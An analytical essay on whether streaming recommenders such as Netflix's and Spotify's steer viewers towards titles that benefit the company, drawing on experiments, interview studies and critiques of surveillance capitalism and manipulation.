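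Some row labels seem to have little to do with the titles beneath them. In early June, the old profile got a row called Grandes vacances, or summer holidays. It contained an animated sea adventure, the French hospital sitcom *H*, and *Grace and Frankie*, a comedy about two older women whose husbands leave them for each other. Buranello and colleagues wondered whether the label was simply seasonal. After the vampire films, they saw a row called Soirée filles, or girls' night, which included the superhero series *The Umbrella Academy*. They suggest marketing may have influenced that label.

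Almost any title fits under a vague label, so a service could use one to promote particular titles, or just as easily to fill a row with titles that have only their high predictions in common. The holiday row included *Grace and Frankie*, which is a Netflix original, and *H*, which is not, so it did not promote only Netflix's own productions. A row called Only on Netflix is easier to interpret because it is openly labeled as promoting exclusive titles.

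### Match scores that always seem high

In 2017, Netflix replaced its star ratings with thumbs and began labeling titles with a percentage match to the viewer's taste. Viewers who see 97% and 98% on many titles may suspect that Netflix inflates the numbers, particularly for its originals.

An honest recommender would also show mostly high scores, because it puts the best matches where people look. Suppose a catalogue has 7,000 titles and their scores for one viewer are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The best 70 all score 99% or more. If she looks at 20 new titles a night, starting with the best matches, she could go five weeks without seeing a score below 90%, even though nine-tenths of the catalogue scores lower.

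She could learn more by searching for films she dislikes. If those score 97% too, the percentage is of little use to her. She could also check whether she enjoys titles marked 98% more than titles marked 80%. Neither test would establish a commercial motive, since a poor model could also give everything a high score. To establish one, she would need to watch many originals and many licensed titles and find that the scores exaggerated her enjoyment of the originals more.

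### How Netflix chooses artwork

In December 2017, Netflix's engineers explained on the company's technology blog how they personalise the image shown for each title. For *Good Will Hunting*, a member who watches many romances might see Matt Damon with Minnie Driver, while a fan of comedies might see Robin Williams.

The method is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which option works best while people are using the service. Netflix first shows members images picked at random from several for the same title. It records who saw each image, what they had watched before and whether they then watched the title. A model learns from these records to predict which image will work best for a person with a given history. Netflix then shows that image most of the time, but keeps trying the others in case the model is wrong.

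The choice of image depends on what the model counts as success. In this invented example, Netflix tests two images for a film on members with similar histories:

| Image | Plays per 1,000 members | Members who finish the film |
|---|---|---|
| Lead actors | 40 | 30 |
| Supporting actors | 60 | 24 |

The picture of the supporting actors gets more plays, but the picture of the lead actors leads more members to finish the film. Among members who saw the supporting actors, 36 started the film and gave up, perhaps because those actors were hardly in it. Only ten gave up after seeing the lead actors. A model trained on plays alone would end up selecting the more misleading picture, without anyone at Netflix having decided to mislead people.

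In October 2018, the writer Stacia L. Brown complained publicly about an image Netflix had shown her for *Like Father*, a comedy starring Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer. It featured two Black supporting actors who, by her estimate, were on screen for perhaps ten minutes. She asked other Black subscribers whether they had noticed the same thing, and several had. One example was *Love Actually*, whose artwork gave Chiwetel Ejiofor far more prominence than his small part in the film did.

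Netflix replied that it did not ask members about their race, gender or ethnicity and personalised artwork only from their viewing history. Both the complaint and the reply can be accurate. If people who watch many films with Black leads are more likely to press play when the artwork shows Black actors, a model can learn to show them that artwork without any information about their race. Many of the people who see it will be Black, so to a subscriber the result looks the same as targeting by race.

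The complaints are good evidence that artwork can misrepresent a film, but weak evidence that Netflix favors its own films. *Like Father* was a Netflix original and *Love Actually* was not, which suggests that the method worked the same way on both. Misleading artwork could still damage trust in the service as a whole, because a viewer disappointed by it has little reason to care which studio made the film.

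### What people believe about recommendations

Folk theories are people's own accounts of how a system works. In a 2020 study, Ignacio Siles and colleagues examined these theories among Spotify users in Costa Rica. They held 30 interviews and four focus groups, and asked people to draw how they thought the recommendations worked. Some participants described Spotify as a social being that watched them and recommended music based on what it saw. Others described it as a machine that would serve them well if they trained it well.

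These theories could affect whether people suspect promotion. A listener who believes she has to train Spotify might blame an unsuitable song on her own careless clicking and not suspect that a record label had accepted a lower royalty to promote it.

Some Netflix users misunderstand how the Top 10 list is compiled. For *User's Dilemma* (2024), Romero Meza and D'Urso interviewed 12 frequent viewers in Colombia, aged 30 to 36, in August 2023. The participants were recruited through a university's alumni network, and each interview lasted about 20 minutes. One participant trusted the Top 10 because they believed users had rated its titles highly. Another thought Netflix compiled the list from their own profile. Both were wrong, because the list ranks titles by how much people in the country watch them.

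Mistakes like these make promotion more effective. If a month on the billboard gets an original into the Top 10, some viewers will take its badge as a sign that it is good, others will take it as a sign that it suits them personally, and neither group will feel that anyone is promoting it.

People can also feel pushed when nobody is promoting anything. One participant described wanting a change after finishing an anime series, but "Netflix keeps pushing more anime your way". Most likely, the recommender gave too much weight to recent viewing. Another participant saw almost nothing but reality shows after watching them for a few days. In the Paris experiment, however, the old profile stopped getting documentary billboards as soon as the researchers switched to children's animation, so Netflix does not always keep showing more of what a viewer recently watched.

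One participant in the same interviews suspected Netflix of hiding titles, having read articles about its "secret catalogue" and concluded that the service had far more than it showed. Netflix does have more than it shows, because no homepage can show thousands of titles, and a recommender that favours popular titles will rarely show this viewer the obscure ones. That doesn't mean Netflix is holding them back for commercial reasons.

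Burak Kiraz looked at promotion more directly in *Navigating Bias in Streaming*, a master's thesis at Aalborg University in Denmark. Kiraz interviewed six Netflix users, had them keep a viewing diary for ten days and then interviewed them again. Kiraz also analysed the app's layout and concluded that it prioritises Netflix's own productions. Participants tended to browse passively. They appreciated personalisation, but many felt that they lacked variety and control.

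The thesis shows how people can like a recommender and feel constrained by it at the same time, but as a student project with six participants, it can't show how common that is. Kiraz also acknowledges following up inconsistently with participants and reports that the study itself changed how some people behaved. Such changes are a problem for any study of whether viewers notice promotion, because someone who has to write down every evening what she watched and why will notice things she would normally scroll past.

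### What one billboard can prove

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that Netflix steers her towards its originals. She opens the app and finds a billboard that looks pushed, for an original unlike anything she has watched. Such a billboard would appear on 60% of evenings if Netflix were steering her. It would also appear on 40% of evenings if Netflix were not, because of new releases, popularity bias and plain mistakes. Her new estimate should be

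**chance of steering = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%**

so one sighting moves her only from 50% to 60%. If she had started at 20%, it would move her to about 27%.

More evenings would help if she counted them all. Each pushed-looking billboard multiplies the odds of steering by 1.5, and each ordinary one divides them by 1.5. But ordinary billboards are easy to forget. The table compares a viewer who remembers all ten evenings with one who remembers only those that annoyed her:

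| Pushed-looking billboards in ten evenings | Estimate from all ten evenings | Estimate from the annoying evenings alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 84% |
| 5 | 50% | 88% |
| 6 | 69% | 92% |

If Netflix were not steering her, a viewer would still see about four such billboards in ten evenings. All ten evenings together should make her less suspicious than she was at the start, but if she remembers only the four with billboards, she will be 84% sure that Netflix is steering her.

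Even a viewer with a perfect memory would need eight more evenings that looked promoted than evenings that looked ordinary to be 95% sure that Netflix was steering her. If it were, reaching that margin would take about 40 evenings on average. Each evening would also have to be independent evidence, which is unlikely. If Netflix promotes one big series for a month, she may see 30 billboards that all result from a single decision.

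These figures assume fairly heavy steering. With a small commercial weight that only reorders titles with nearly equal scores, a billboard that looks pushed might appear on 42% of evenings instead of 40%. Seeing it once would raise the subscriber's estimate of the chance of steering from 50% to 51%. She could not detect steering this slight by watching her own homepage.

Viewers could detect promotion more reliably by comparing home pages. If the same Netflix original appeared on the billboards of ten people with very different tastes, it would be hard to believe that the recommender had made ten similar mistakes. But Netflix might give every major release a turn on the billboard, whoever made it. To rule that out, the ten would have to check whether major licensed releases got the same treatment.

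No one outside Netflix knows the true percentages. The French experiment shows how to record what appears with any steering in place, but measuring what would appear without it would require a version of Netflix that gives no weight to commercial interests.

### Experiments with biased recommendations

Experiments on other systems suggest that people can sense a problem with recommendations and still be influenced by them. In 2003, Dan Cosley and colleagues asked MovieLens users to rate films again. For some films, the site showed a predicted rating that the researchers had raised or lowered by a full star. Users' new ratings moved towards the false predictions, but they were also less satisfied with the system when its predictions were false, which suggests that they noticed a drop in quality.

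Manipulation made people like the system less, which is reassuring because it would give a company that values its reputation a reason to avoid it. But the manipulation still worked. A full star is also a large error on a five-star scale, and these people had already seen the films. A subscriber deciding whether to try an unfamiliar series has much less to check the recommendation against.

Warning people about bias may not make them much better at finding it. In a 2015 paper, Bo Xiao and Izak Benbasat reported an online shopping experiment with recommendation software that was sometimes biased towards the seller. A plain warning helped people recognise biased recommendations, but it also led them to mistake unbiased ones for biased ones more often. Advice on how to check for bias could reduce these mistakes.

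In the billboard example, a plain warning mainly raises the viewer's starting estimate of the chance that Netflix is steering her. If she begins at 80% instead of 50%, one billboard that looks pushed takes her to about 86%, whether or not Netflix is steering her. Advice on what to compare would be more useful because it would give her better evidence. But unlike a shopper, who can compare a recommended camera's price and features with those of its rivals, a viewer can't compare two series she hasn't seen.

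In the MovieLens experiment by Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, described earlier, recommendations changed people's expectations most when they were unsure about a film. This suggests that unfamiliar films would suffer most if subscribers stopped believing recommendations. Well-known hits would lose little, because people already have opinions about them, but an unfamiliar film might never reach a viewer it would have suited. Promoting originals too heavily might therefore make it harder for Netflix to find an audience for its less famous titles, including its own.

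### Whether distrust changes what people do

Most participants in the Colombian interviews complained about Netflix but still relied on its recommendations, a conflict Romero Meza and D'Urso call a user's dilemma. Eleven of the 12 described negative feelings such as frustration, boredom or stress when using Netflix, and 11 thought its recommendations lacked variety. Yet 11 also used the recommendation lists as their main way of choosing what to watch, and nine would choose to keep them. Nine said they were generally satisfied with what they ended up watching.

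Relying on lists one dislikes may not be much of a contradiction, because a person can still prefer them to browsing thousands of titles unaided. Ten participants said that the lists saved them time. Reliance shows that recommendations are better than the alternatives people have, but not that people believe the recommendations are impartial.

Participants also reported spending 10 to 30 minutes looking for something to watch. In 2015, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimated that a typical Netflix member loses patience after 60 to 90 seconds. Part of the gap may come from memory, since people remember a long, fruitless search better than a quick choice. The interviews were also about finding something new, whereas Netflix's figure may have included many visits in which people wanted to continue a series.

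Ten of the 12 interviewees had closed Netflix without choosing anything. One said this happened about 70% of the time and usually ended with a switch to YouTube, whose recommendations they found better. Another turned to HBO or Amazon Prime, and others switched off the television. This is the clearest evidence in the interviews that poor recommendations lead people to watch less Netflix, although it depends on their own estimates.

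People who left Netflix without choosing a title attributed this to tiredness, long searches and a lack of appealing titles, rather than distrust of Netflix's motives. All three participants who would rather do without the recommendation lists had left without choosing, but so had seven of the nine who wanted to keep them, and the sample is too small for that difference to mean anything. The researchers did not ask whether anyone suspected commercial promotion, so the interviews cannot show whether suspicion makes people leave.

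Ignoring the recommendations takes effort. One participant complained that uninteresting rows covered much of the screen, couldn't be removed and could take several minutes to scroll past. Half the participants also looked to friends or online sources, but one of them noticed that friends' suggestions were usually in the Top 10 anyway. If those friends chose from their own homepages, a viewer who avoids Netflix's recommendations may still get the same titles from people she trusts more.

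Larger surveys measure reliance more often than suspicion. Buranello and colleagues cite a 2025 article in *CSI Magazine* which reported that 30% of people aged 25 to 34 and 31% of households with young children relied more on recommendation algorithms than on advice from friends and family. Many people in both groups presumably still preferred human advice, as did most of the Netflix users interviewed at the University of Chicago. But viewers may prefer a friend's advice because the friend knows them better, rather than because they think Netflix has an ulterior motive.

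Distrust could also make recommendations worse. Ten of the Colombian participants did not use the thumbs buttons, and some said they doubted that rating a title changed anything. Netflix can still infer their opinions from what they watch, but it loses one of its few ways to detect that someone finished a series and regretted it.

In a November 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Ted Sarandos, one of Netflix's two chief executives, responded to the complaint that there is nothing left to watch on the service. Jucan (2026), in *Cum răspunde șeful Netflix afirmației*, reports that Sarandos acknowledged that Netflix can make mistakes when it suggests titles. According to Koumpouras (2026), in *Netflix*, the company, which has more than 325 million subscribers, is now focusing on increasing viewing time and improving algorithms that often "hide" titles from users.

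Sarandos attributes the problem to wrong predictions. This is plausible, but a subscriber would have the same experience if Netflix had ranked films she would love lower for commercial reasons. A rise in viewing time would not show that Netflix had solved her problem, since the increase could come from people who never had trouble finding something to watch.

Nobody has shown that suspecting a streaming service of promotion causes people to cancel. Leung and colleagues linked cancellations to licensed series leaving Netflix, but those subscribers had lost something to watch, whatever they thought of the recommendations. Pandora's experiments come closer. Cutting Universal's songs by 30% slightly reduced listening, but Pandora did not tell listeners about the change, so the experiments did not test how they respond when they suspect its motives.

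Subscribers who distrust a service's recommendations may still keep paying for it. Genevieve Capolongo, who sued Spotify over Discovery Mode, was still using and paying for the service in September 2025, two months before she filed her complaint. She may have discovered the practice only shortly before suing, or she may have distrusted the recommendations but still wanted the catalogue. For many subscribers, the service is probably worth the price even if they have to find some of the music themselves.

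To measure the effect of suspicion alone, a service would have to keep its recommendations the same and vary only what people knew about them. It could tell a random group of subscribers that commercial considerations affect some placements, tell a comparison group nothing, and then track searches, plays from recommended rows and cancellations in both. To detect a rise in monthly cancellations from 2% to 2.1%, each group would need about 240,000 people, according to the formula that Chou gives for A/B tests. That is far more than any interview study could include, but a typical group in the Netflix tests that Chou analysed was about 20 times as large.

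## The charge that prediction is used to manage behaviour

Several scholars accuse companies that collect data on people's behaviour of predicting that behaviour in order to control it. This charge is broader than a viewer's complaint that Netflix is pushing a particular series. On this view, a recommender could be objectionable even if it gave no weight to what each title earns. Most of these critics wrote about Google and Facebook, so parts of their argument fit a paid streaming service badly.

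### Zuboff's argument

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) makes the best-known version of the charge, which begins with records of people's behaviour. The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism* recounts that Google at first matched adverts only to search terms. The company also recorded what people clicked and how long they stayed, but used those records only to improve the service. In 2003 it filed a patent for using them to target adverts. Zuboff calls data collected beyond what a company uses to improve its service "behavioural surplus".

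The company then uses machine learning to turn the surplus into predictions of what each person will do, and sells those predictions to other businesses. Zuboff calls this trade a behavioural futures market. An advertiser can take part without seeing anyone's records. It pays for a better chance that the person who sees its advert will respond.

Competition pushes companies to make their predictions more accurate, and they start by collecting more kinds of data, including data on people's voices and emotions. Zuboff argues that they eventually discover that the best way to make a forecast come true is to influence the person it concerns. One of her examples is *Pokémon Go*, a phone game that sent players through real streets to catch virtual creatures and steered them towards shops and restaurants that had paid to take part. Suppose a café pays the company 50 cents for each player who comes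 in. If 10 out of 100 players would come anyway, the company earns $5. If the game puts a rare creature beside the till and 40 come, the company earns $20, although it knows no more about the players than before.

Zuboff accepts some uses of behavioural data. A company that collects it with permission, and only to improve its product, falls outside her definition of surveillance capitalism. Her model of a better arrangement is the Aware Home, a house full of sensors that researchers at Georgia Tech designed in 2000. Its occupants would have controlled everything the sensors recorded. By contrast, two London scholars calculated that a buyer of one Google Nest thermostat would need to review nearly a thousand contracts to understand where the data might go.

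### How well the argument fits a subscription service

To deliver a film, Netflix has to know which one a subscriber is watching and where she paused it. It does not need to record which trailers she watched or which titles she passed over, but it uses those records to train the recommender. By Zuboff's definition, this use improves the service as long as the recommender serves the viewer. If the recommender also favours titles for what they earn, the same records serve both purposes, and it is unclear whether their use still counts as improving the service.

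FEE, an American free-market advocacy group, rejects the idea that companies take such data from people, pointing out that most of what Google knows about a person comes from that person using Google's computers. This is a reasonable reply to the accusation of theft, and Netflix can hardly avoid knowing which films it streams to a viewer. But owning the computers that hold the data doesn't entitle a company to use it however it likes, just as a doctor can't use patients' notes however she likes because she owns the filing cabinet.

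The Social Science Research Council's summary of Zuboff's book describes markets where predictions about people "are bought and sold". Such a market is harder to find in streaming. On a plan without adverts, nobody outside Netflix buys its forecast that a subscriber will enjoy a thriller. Netflix uses the forecast to arrange the subscriber's page and gains if they keep paying.

Other parts of the streaming business fit Zuboff's account more closely. Companies pay to reach people on Netflix's advertising plan, and if viewing histories help decide who sees which advert, those histories are a surplus in Zuboff's sense. Spotify's Discovery Mode is more like *Pokémon Go*, because a record label pays for the promotion only when someone plays the song. Netflix can also profit from predictions without selling them, for instance by using its estimates of a title's value when it negotiates licences.

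Every recommender influences behaviour, but Zuboff claims more specifically that companies do this to make people predictable. Suppose a subscriber divides her evenings equally between dramas, comedies and documentaries. If the service guesses comedy every night, it is right a third of the time. If it fills her page with comedies until she watches them four nights out of five, the same guess is right 80% of the time, even though the service has learned nothing more about her. Netflix has little reason to want this for its own sake, because she pays the same fee however hard she is to predict, and she might cancel if she got bored. A company that had bought advertising space in comedies would benefit more.

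Zuboff also writes that the most predictive data come from intervening in what people do. Netflix's A/B tests fit that description, but they can also help viewers if the company measures whether a change made them worse off and acts on the result.

The argument is weakest on who the customer is. Zuboff contrasts industrial companies, which needed the public as workers and customers, with companies like Google, which she considers largely independent of the people they study. Netflix gets nearly all its revenue from the viewers it studies, and they can leave more easily than Google's users can. In Current Affairs' *Putting the ‘Capitalism’ in ‘Surveillance Capitalism’* (2021), a writer describes feeling guilty about relying on Google but unable to escape it, because its products are part of working life and education. Cancelling Netflix only means losing some television. The threat of cancellation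 gives viewers some protection that Google's users lack, although the example of the $15 subscription showed its limits.

Zuboff has not always applied her argument to the same range of companies. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, she said the logic of surveillance capitalism had spread to "every service described as 'personalized'", which would include Netflix and Spotify. *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022) names Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft as the giants. Google, Apple and Amazon also run video services. A company that sells phones, groceries or a great deal of advertising has more ways to profit from knowing what someone watches, so the argument probably fits Amazon's Prime Video better than Netflix.

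Lengyel's master's thesis, *Does the Netflix recommender system produce customer utility?* (2021), applies the charge directly to Netflix, describing the company as successfully engaging in surveillance capitalism. The thesis, written before Netflix sold adverts, treats recommending a film as a way of modifying, or at least influencing, behaviour. That definition is broad enough to cover a bookseller who suggests a novel. Lengyel's survey found that trust and curation affected people's use of the recommender, while transparency did not affect how useful or easy they found it. The survey was not designed to test whether Netflix changes what people watch for its own benefit.

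### Recommenders as traps

People who build recommenders sometimes describe their work in terms close to Zuboff's. The anthropologist Nick Seaver did fieldwork with developers of American music recommenders between 2011 and 2016 for *Captivating algorithms* (2018). The chief scientist of a radio service, whom Seaver calls Mike, said the service played new listeners the hits to keep them coming back: "In the beginning, I'm just trying to get you hooked." Mike saw no conflict between serving listeners and getting them addicted. Hits are also the safest guess about what a new listener will like, because the service has no data on her.

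Seaver compares recommenders to animal traps, drawing on a survey that the museum curator Otis Mason published in 1900. Mason observed that a hunter has to study what each species eats, likes and fears, because a trap works only if the animal acts as the hunter expects. A recommender also depends on knowledge of habits and works only if someone presses play. For Seaver, the comparison shows how hard it is to separate persuasion from force, since the animal enters the trap by itself but does so in response to what the hunter has arranged.

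The comparison also helps to explain why companies stopped judging recommenders by their ability to predict ratings. The standard measure was root mean square error:

**RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)**

Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight, so a two-star error on one film counts as much as one-star errors on four films. By the time Netflix awarded its $1 million prize for reducing this measure of error, researchers were losing confidence in it. People gave the same film different ratings on different days, which limited how accurate any prediction could be. Surveys also found that beyond a certain point, lower error did not make users more satisfied.

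Companies turned to records of use and to what Seaver calls captivation metrics, such as the length of a session or the number of people who open an app each day. In 2012, Netflix's engineers wrote that they now focused on members' enjoyment, which they measured by how long people watched and stayed subscribed. They had a good reason to abandon ratings, but they were now treating staying as proof of satisfaction. Seaver found that this eased a tension inside companies, where developers wanted to help users and business staff wanted to capture them. Because the same number measured both aims, neither group had to notice when the aims diverged.

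Unlike a trapped animal, a subscriber can cancel. Seaver answers that some traps work slowly, by creating surroundings that both support and limit people's activities. On this account, everyone lives within other people's designs, so the useful question is whose purposes a trap serves. A viewer who gave up Netflix for a broadcaster's schedule would still be choosing from someone else's arrangement. The trap metaphor is useful for describing how a service keeps its subscribers, but it applies equally to a subscriber who stays for films she loves and one who stays out of habit.

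### Nudges that adapt to each person

Economist Richard Thaler and legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea of a nudge, which changes people's behaviour in a predictable way without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. Putting the salad in front of the lasagne is a nudge. Yeung (2016) argues in *‘Hypernudge’* that companies can now personalise nudges and update them continuously, and gives product recommendation engines as an example.

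Yeung compares a speed hump, which slows every vehicle in the same way, including ambulances, with Google Maps, which suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, works out another from her new position. Netflix can similarly adapt the later rows of the homepage during a single visit. But while the driver chooses her own destination, a Netflix subscriber seldom tells the system what she wants. When she passes over one suggestion, the system chooses another to serve a goal that Netflix set, such as a high score for plays and completion.

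In Yeung's account, information flows in three directions. The company adjusts the choices it offers a person in response to her own behaviour and to trends across the whole population, and it keeps the data for other uses. A recommender needs the first two to work. Zuboff's objection applies mainly to the other uses.

Yeung also stresses how hard it is to notice what a company leaves out. A diner who takes the salad can still see the lasagne behind it, but a subscriber can't see which of several thousand titles Netflix left off the first few rows, so she can't tell that a better film was available. Yeung considers this a serious weakness in the argument that competition will discipline companies, since people can't leave over omissions they don't know about.

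Liberal philosophers reply to Yeung that other people's actions always affect the choices open to us, and that someone who takes the last seat at a bar does the next customer no wrong. In their view, a company respects people's autonomy if it explains how it arranges their options and they agree. Yeung doubts that such agreement means much and compares it to a compulsive gambler's. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll described how casinos use data to give players what they want while maximising their losses, a relationship she called asymmetric collusion.

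The comparison with gambling partly fits a person who binges every night and regrets it, but it barely fits someone who watches two films a week and enjoys both. Unlike a casino, which earns more the longer a gambler plays, Netflix gets most of its revenue from fixed fees.

### A test for manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) offers a more precise test. It defines manipulation as intentionally influencing someone's decisions in a way that is hidden from them. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as a bias or a moment of distress, and the influence is more worrying the more closely they tailor it to one person. Of these features, only the hiddenness is essential to the definition.

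Their example is a martini lover who should not drink. If friends parade martinis in front of him, he knows what they are doing and the choice is still his. If other friends secretly arrange for him to see articles about the calories in alcohol, they have manipulated him, even though he is better off sober.

Sunstein objected that "hidden" is too vague, since nobody understands every influence on their decisions. Susser and colleagues answer that people make decisions using reliable assumptions. A smoker who sees a gruesome warning on a cigarette packet assumes that health officials want her to stop. If she later learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, she would rightly feel manipulated, even though the picture had not changed. Similarly, a subscriber who sees a row called Top Picks for You assumes that Netflix picked the titles to suit her. If the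 service had secretly moved some of them up because they were cheap, it would have exploited that assumption.

They consider native advertising, which imitates ordinary content, an especially clear case of manipulation. A song promoted in return for a lower royalty comes close to this if nothing on screen distinguishes it from other songs. Spotify publicly describes this arrangement, which it calls Discovery Mode, but that doesn't help listeners who haven't read the description.

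Susser and colleagues compare Uber's practice of offering drivers their next passenger before the current trip ends to autoplay on Netflix. The practice exploits people's need for time to decide, but drivers can see what is happening and probably feel pressured more than tricked. Susser and colleagues therefore don't regard it as obviously manipulative, though they allow that it may be wrong for other reasons. Autoplay can therefore lengthen viewing in ways that people regret without counting as manipulation under their test.

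Personalised artwork is a harder case. Viewers may not know that Netflix chose an image for them, and a picture of an actor who is hardly in the film gives them a false impression of it. But the definition requires someone to intend to hide the influence, and an algorithm that learns which image gets the most plays has no such intention. Susser and colleagues partly allow for this by also condemning practices that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. After subscribers complained about misleading images in 2018, Netflix had some reason to expect more such images.

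Under this test, secretly timing recommendations for when viewers are least able to resist would be worse than any of these practices. Susser and colleagues write that Uber's prompts to keep driving would become manipulative if the company secretly timed them for when drivers had bills to pay. A streaming service could similarly learn which subscribers can't stop watching when they are tired and save its most gripping series for eleven at night. Netflix already uses the time of day to make predictions, for good reasons, and a model rewarded only for viewing might learn to do this without anyone intending it, though there is no evidence that Netflix's model has.

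In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that manipulation harms people even when it helps them reach their own goals, because they no longer understand why they act as they do. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the pictures for his own walls even though an expert might choose better ones. Some people presumably feel the same about films. Many others are happy to let Netflix decide on a tired evening, and knowingly handing over a choice is different from losing it. In *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), Klenk and Hancock reply that philosophers can't establish a loss of autonomy by definition and need to test for it.

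### Ordinary capitalism, market power and unavoidable influence

In *Big Other* (2015), Zuboff claimed that surveillance capitalism departs in important ways from the market capitalism of earlier centuries. The writer Evgeny Morozov disputed this in *Capitalism's New Clothes*, a 2019 essay in *The Baffler*. He argued that companies have always pursued profit by whatever means worked, and that collecting data is one of those means. In his view, Zuboff treats data collection as the force driving everything else without showing that this explains companies' behaviour better than the ordinary search for profit does.

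The history of television supports Morozov to some extent. Long before streaming, broadcasters measured audiences and sold them to advertisers, and they scheduled new sitcoms after popular ones so that people would leave the set on. Pandora's steering experiments also support him, because the company didn't need an intimate profile of anyone to run them. But broadcasters could not give each household its own schedule or test thousands of changes a year, so streaming may affect viewers in new ways even though the motive is familiar.

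Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, made a different objection in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He thinks Zuboff takes technology companies' boasts about their powers of persuasion too seriously. He argues that much of what looks like persuasion is just finding people who were already inclined to buy, and that the companies' real power comes from dominating their markets.

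Netflix's own research partly supports Doctorow. About half of the apparent effect of a recommendation comes from choosing viewers who were already keen on the title, but the other half means that persuasion, or at least prominence, also matters. Market power is less clear-cut in streaming than in web search, because Netflix has several large rivals. It keeps viewers mainly through exclusive titles such as *Bridgerton*.

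Another common reply is that all curation influences people. Thaler and Sunstein argue that anyone who designs a menu or an app will affect what people choose, whether or not they mean to. An alphabetical homepage would help films beginning with A, and a list of new releases would help the studios that release the most. Even a random page would probably put some people off watching. This is a good argument against demanding a neutral recommender, but it doesn't justify any particular order, and viewers can still ask why a platform chose the one it did.

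### Criticism of Netflix's faith in data

Alex Cranz, in The A.V. Club's *Netflix broke itself breaking Hollywood* (October 2026), argues that Netflix relies too much on data and understands its audience too little. According to Cranz, the company has spent years promoting data as the final judge of taste. When people complained about cancelled series, the usual answer was that Netflix had the numbers to justify its decisions. Cranz, who used to run a newsroom, admits that charts of audience data are seductive but says that many websites ruined themselves by following them. The essay appeared after Netflix replaced its head of content and cut about a thousand jobs, while its share price was falling.

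Cranz's best example is *KPop Demon Hunters*, Netflix's biggest film success, which surprised the company so much that it had no merchandise ready for the first few months. A company with firm control over its audience's behaviour would presumably have expected the hit. But forecasting demand for a film nobody has seen is much harder than predicting whether a particular subscriber will play an existing one, so Netflix could be bad at forecasting hits and still predict individual viewing well.

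The essay doesn't show that data caused Netflix's troubles. Cranz also blames a shortage of famous franchises and a lack of other businesses, such as theme parks. Ted Sarandos told investors that the company needed "better execution in the U.S.", where it was still growing but more slowly than he wanted. Netflix's quarterly profit had just risen by nearly 44%, so "broke itself" is an exaggeration.

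### Telling harmful management from useful help

Higher viewing can't settle whether a feature helps people or manages them. A service could learn more by randomly dividing viewers into three groups. One would go without the feature, another would have it as usual, and the third would have it with a plain explanation of how it works, shown at the moment of choice. The next day, the service would ask everyone which of the hours they had watched they were glad of. These invented results show four possible outcomes:

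| | Extra hours per 1,000 viewers | Extra hours when viewers know how it works | Extra hours they are glad of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful help | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Open temptation | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Hidden manipulation | 100 | 15 | 20 |
| Well-meant manipulation | 100 | 15 | 90 |

The last two columns measure different things. If viewing hours fall after a feature is explained, that suggests the feature depended on people not understanding it, which is the concern of Susser and colleagues. Regretted hours suggest that the feature served people badly, whether or not they understood it. Autoplay might turn out to be an open temptation. A service that secretly promoted documentaries to people who wanted to watch more of them might produce the pattern in the bottom row.

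Real results would be harder to interpret. If viewers ignored the explanation, a hidden influence would look open, and a badly worded explanation could put people off good recommendations. Susser and colleagues also hold that a person can be manipulated into doing what she would have done anyway, so steady viewing hours would not completely rule out manipulation.

A company's past decisions would also help show its motive. Releasing a change that raises both viewing and satisfaction is consistent with either motive. An investigator with access to internal records could look for tests in which viewing rose while satisfaction fell, and see how often the company kept those changes. If it usually did, Zuboff's account would look much stronger.

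To find out whether recommendations change people's tastes, a service would have to keep tracking people after the recommendations stopped. Spotify did this briefly in its podcast experiment. Most of the effects on what people played faded afterwards, which suggests that the personalised shelf did little to change their tastes. But two weeks with one shelf is a weak test of what years of recommendations might do.

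## Disclosure, viewer controls and legal rules

A subscriber may get poor recommendations because the service predicts her taste badly, counts viewing she later regrets as a success, or favours titles that earn or save it money. Few remedies address more than one of these faults. For example, a label on a promoted series won't improve a bad prediction, and a better thumbs button won't stop Netflix from favouring its own productions.

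### Labels on promoted titles

A label tells the viewer that a title's position partly reflects the company's interests, without changing the ranking. The service has to decide which titles to label. Ownership is a poor guide, because an original may be at the top only because the viewer would love it. A more exact method would be to rank the page twice, once as usual and once with the commercial weight *w* set to zero, and label every title that the weight had moved up.

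In the earlier example, the licensed film was worth 8 to the viewer, and the original series was worth 5 to her and 4 to the service. If the commercial weight *w* is 1, the series scores 9 and gets a label, because it would rank below the film without that weight. If the film is worth only 5.1 and *w* is 0.05, the series scores 5.2 and gets the same label, although she loses almost nothing. A service could avoid such labels by setting a minimum commercial bonus for labelling a title.

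Ranking the page twice would still miss the effects of earlier promotion. After a month on the billboard, the series might rank first even with *w* at zero, so it would have no label.

Research on advertising suggests that many people would overlook the labels. In 2016, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested disclosures on adverts that look like news articles. In their first experiment, fewer than one reader in ten recognised the article as an advert. Plain words such as "advertising" helped more readers recognise the advert than vaguer ones did, but readers who recognised it tended to think less of it. A streaming service that chose its own wording would therefore have a reason to keep it vague.

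A service might still gain from disclosure that outsiders could check. In Drugov and Jeon's model, subscribers pay less because they expect bias, and the service cannot convince them otherwise. An independent auditor with access to the ranking software could solve that problem by confirming that *w* was zero.

### Explanations and published criteria

An explanation such as "Because you watched" followed by a title mainly helps a viewer spot wrong predictions. If the title is a cartoon her nephew chose, she knows why her page has filled with animation. But if a recommended series also had a commercial bonus, Netflix could truthfully say that it resembles what she has watched and leave out the bonus.

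Explanations can also work as advertising. In 2005, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney had people rate books twice, first after seeing only a recommender's explanation and then after seeing information about the book itself. When the explanation showed how similar readers had rated a book, people tended to overestimate how much they would like it. Their estimates were more accurate when the explanation listed words the book shared with books they had liked. A service that chose explanations by how many plays they got might well choose the kind that misleads people, as can happen with artwork.

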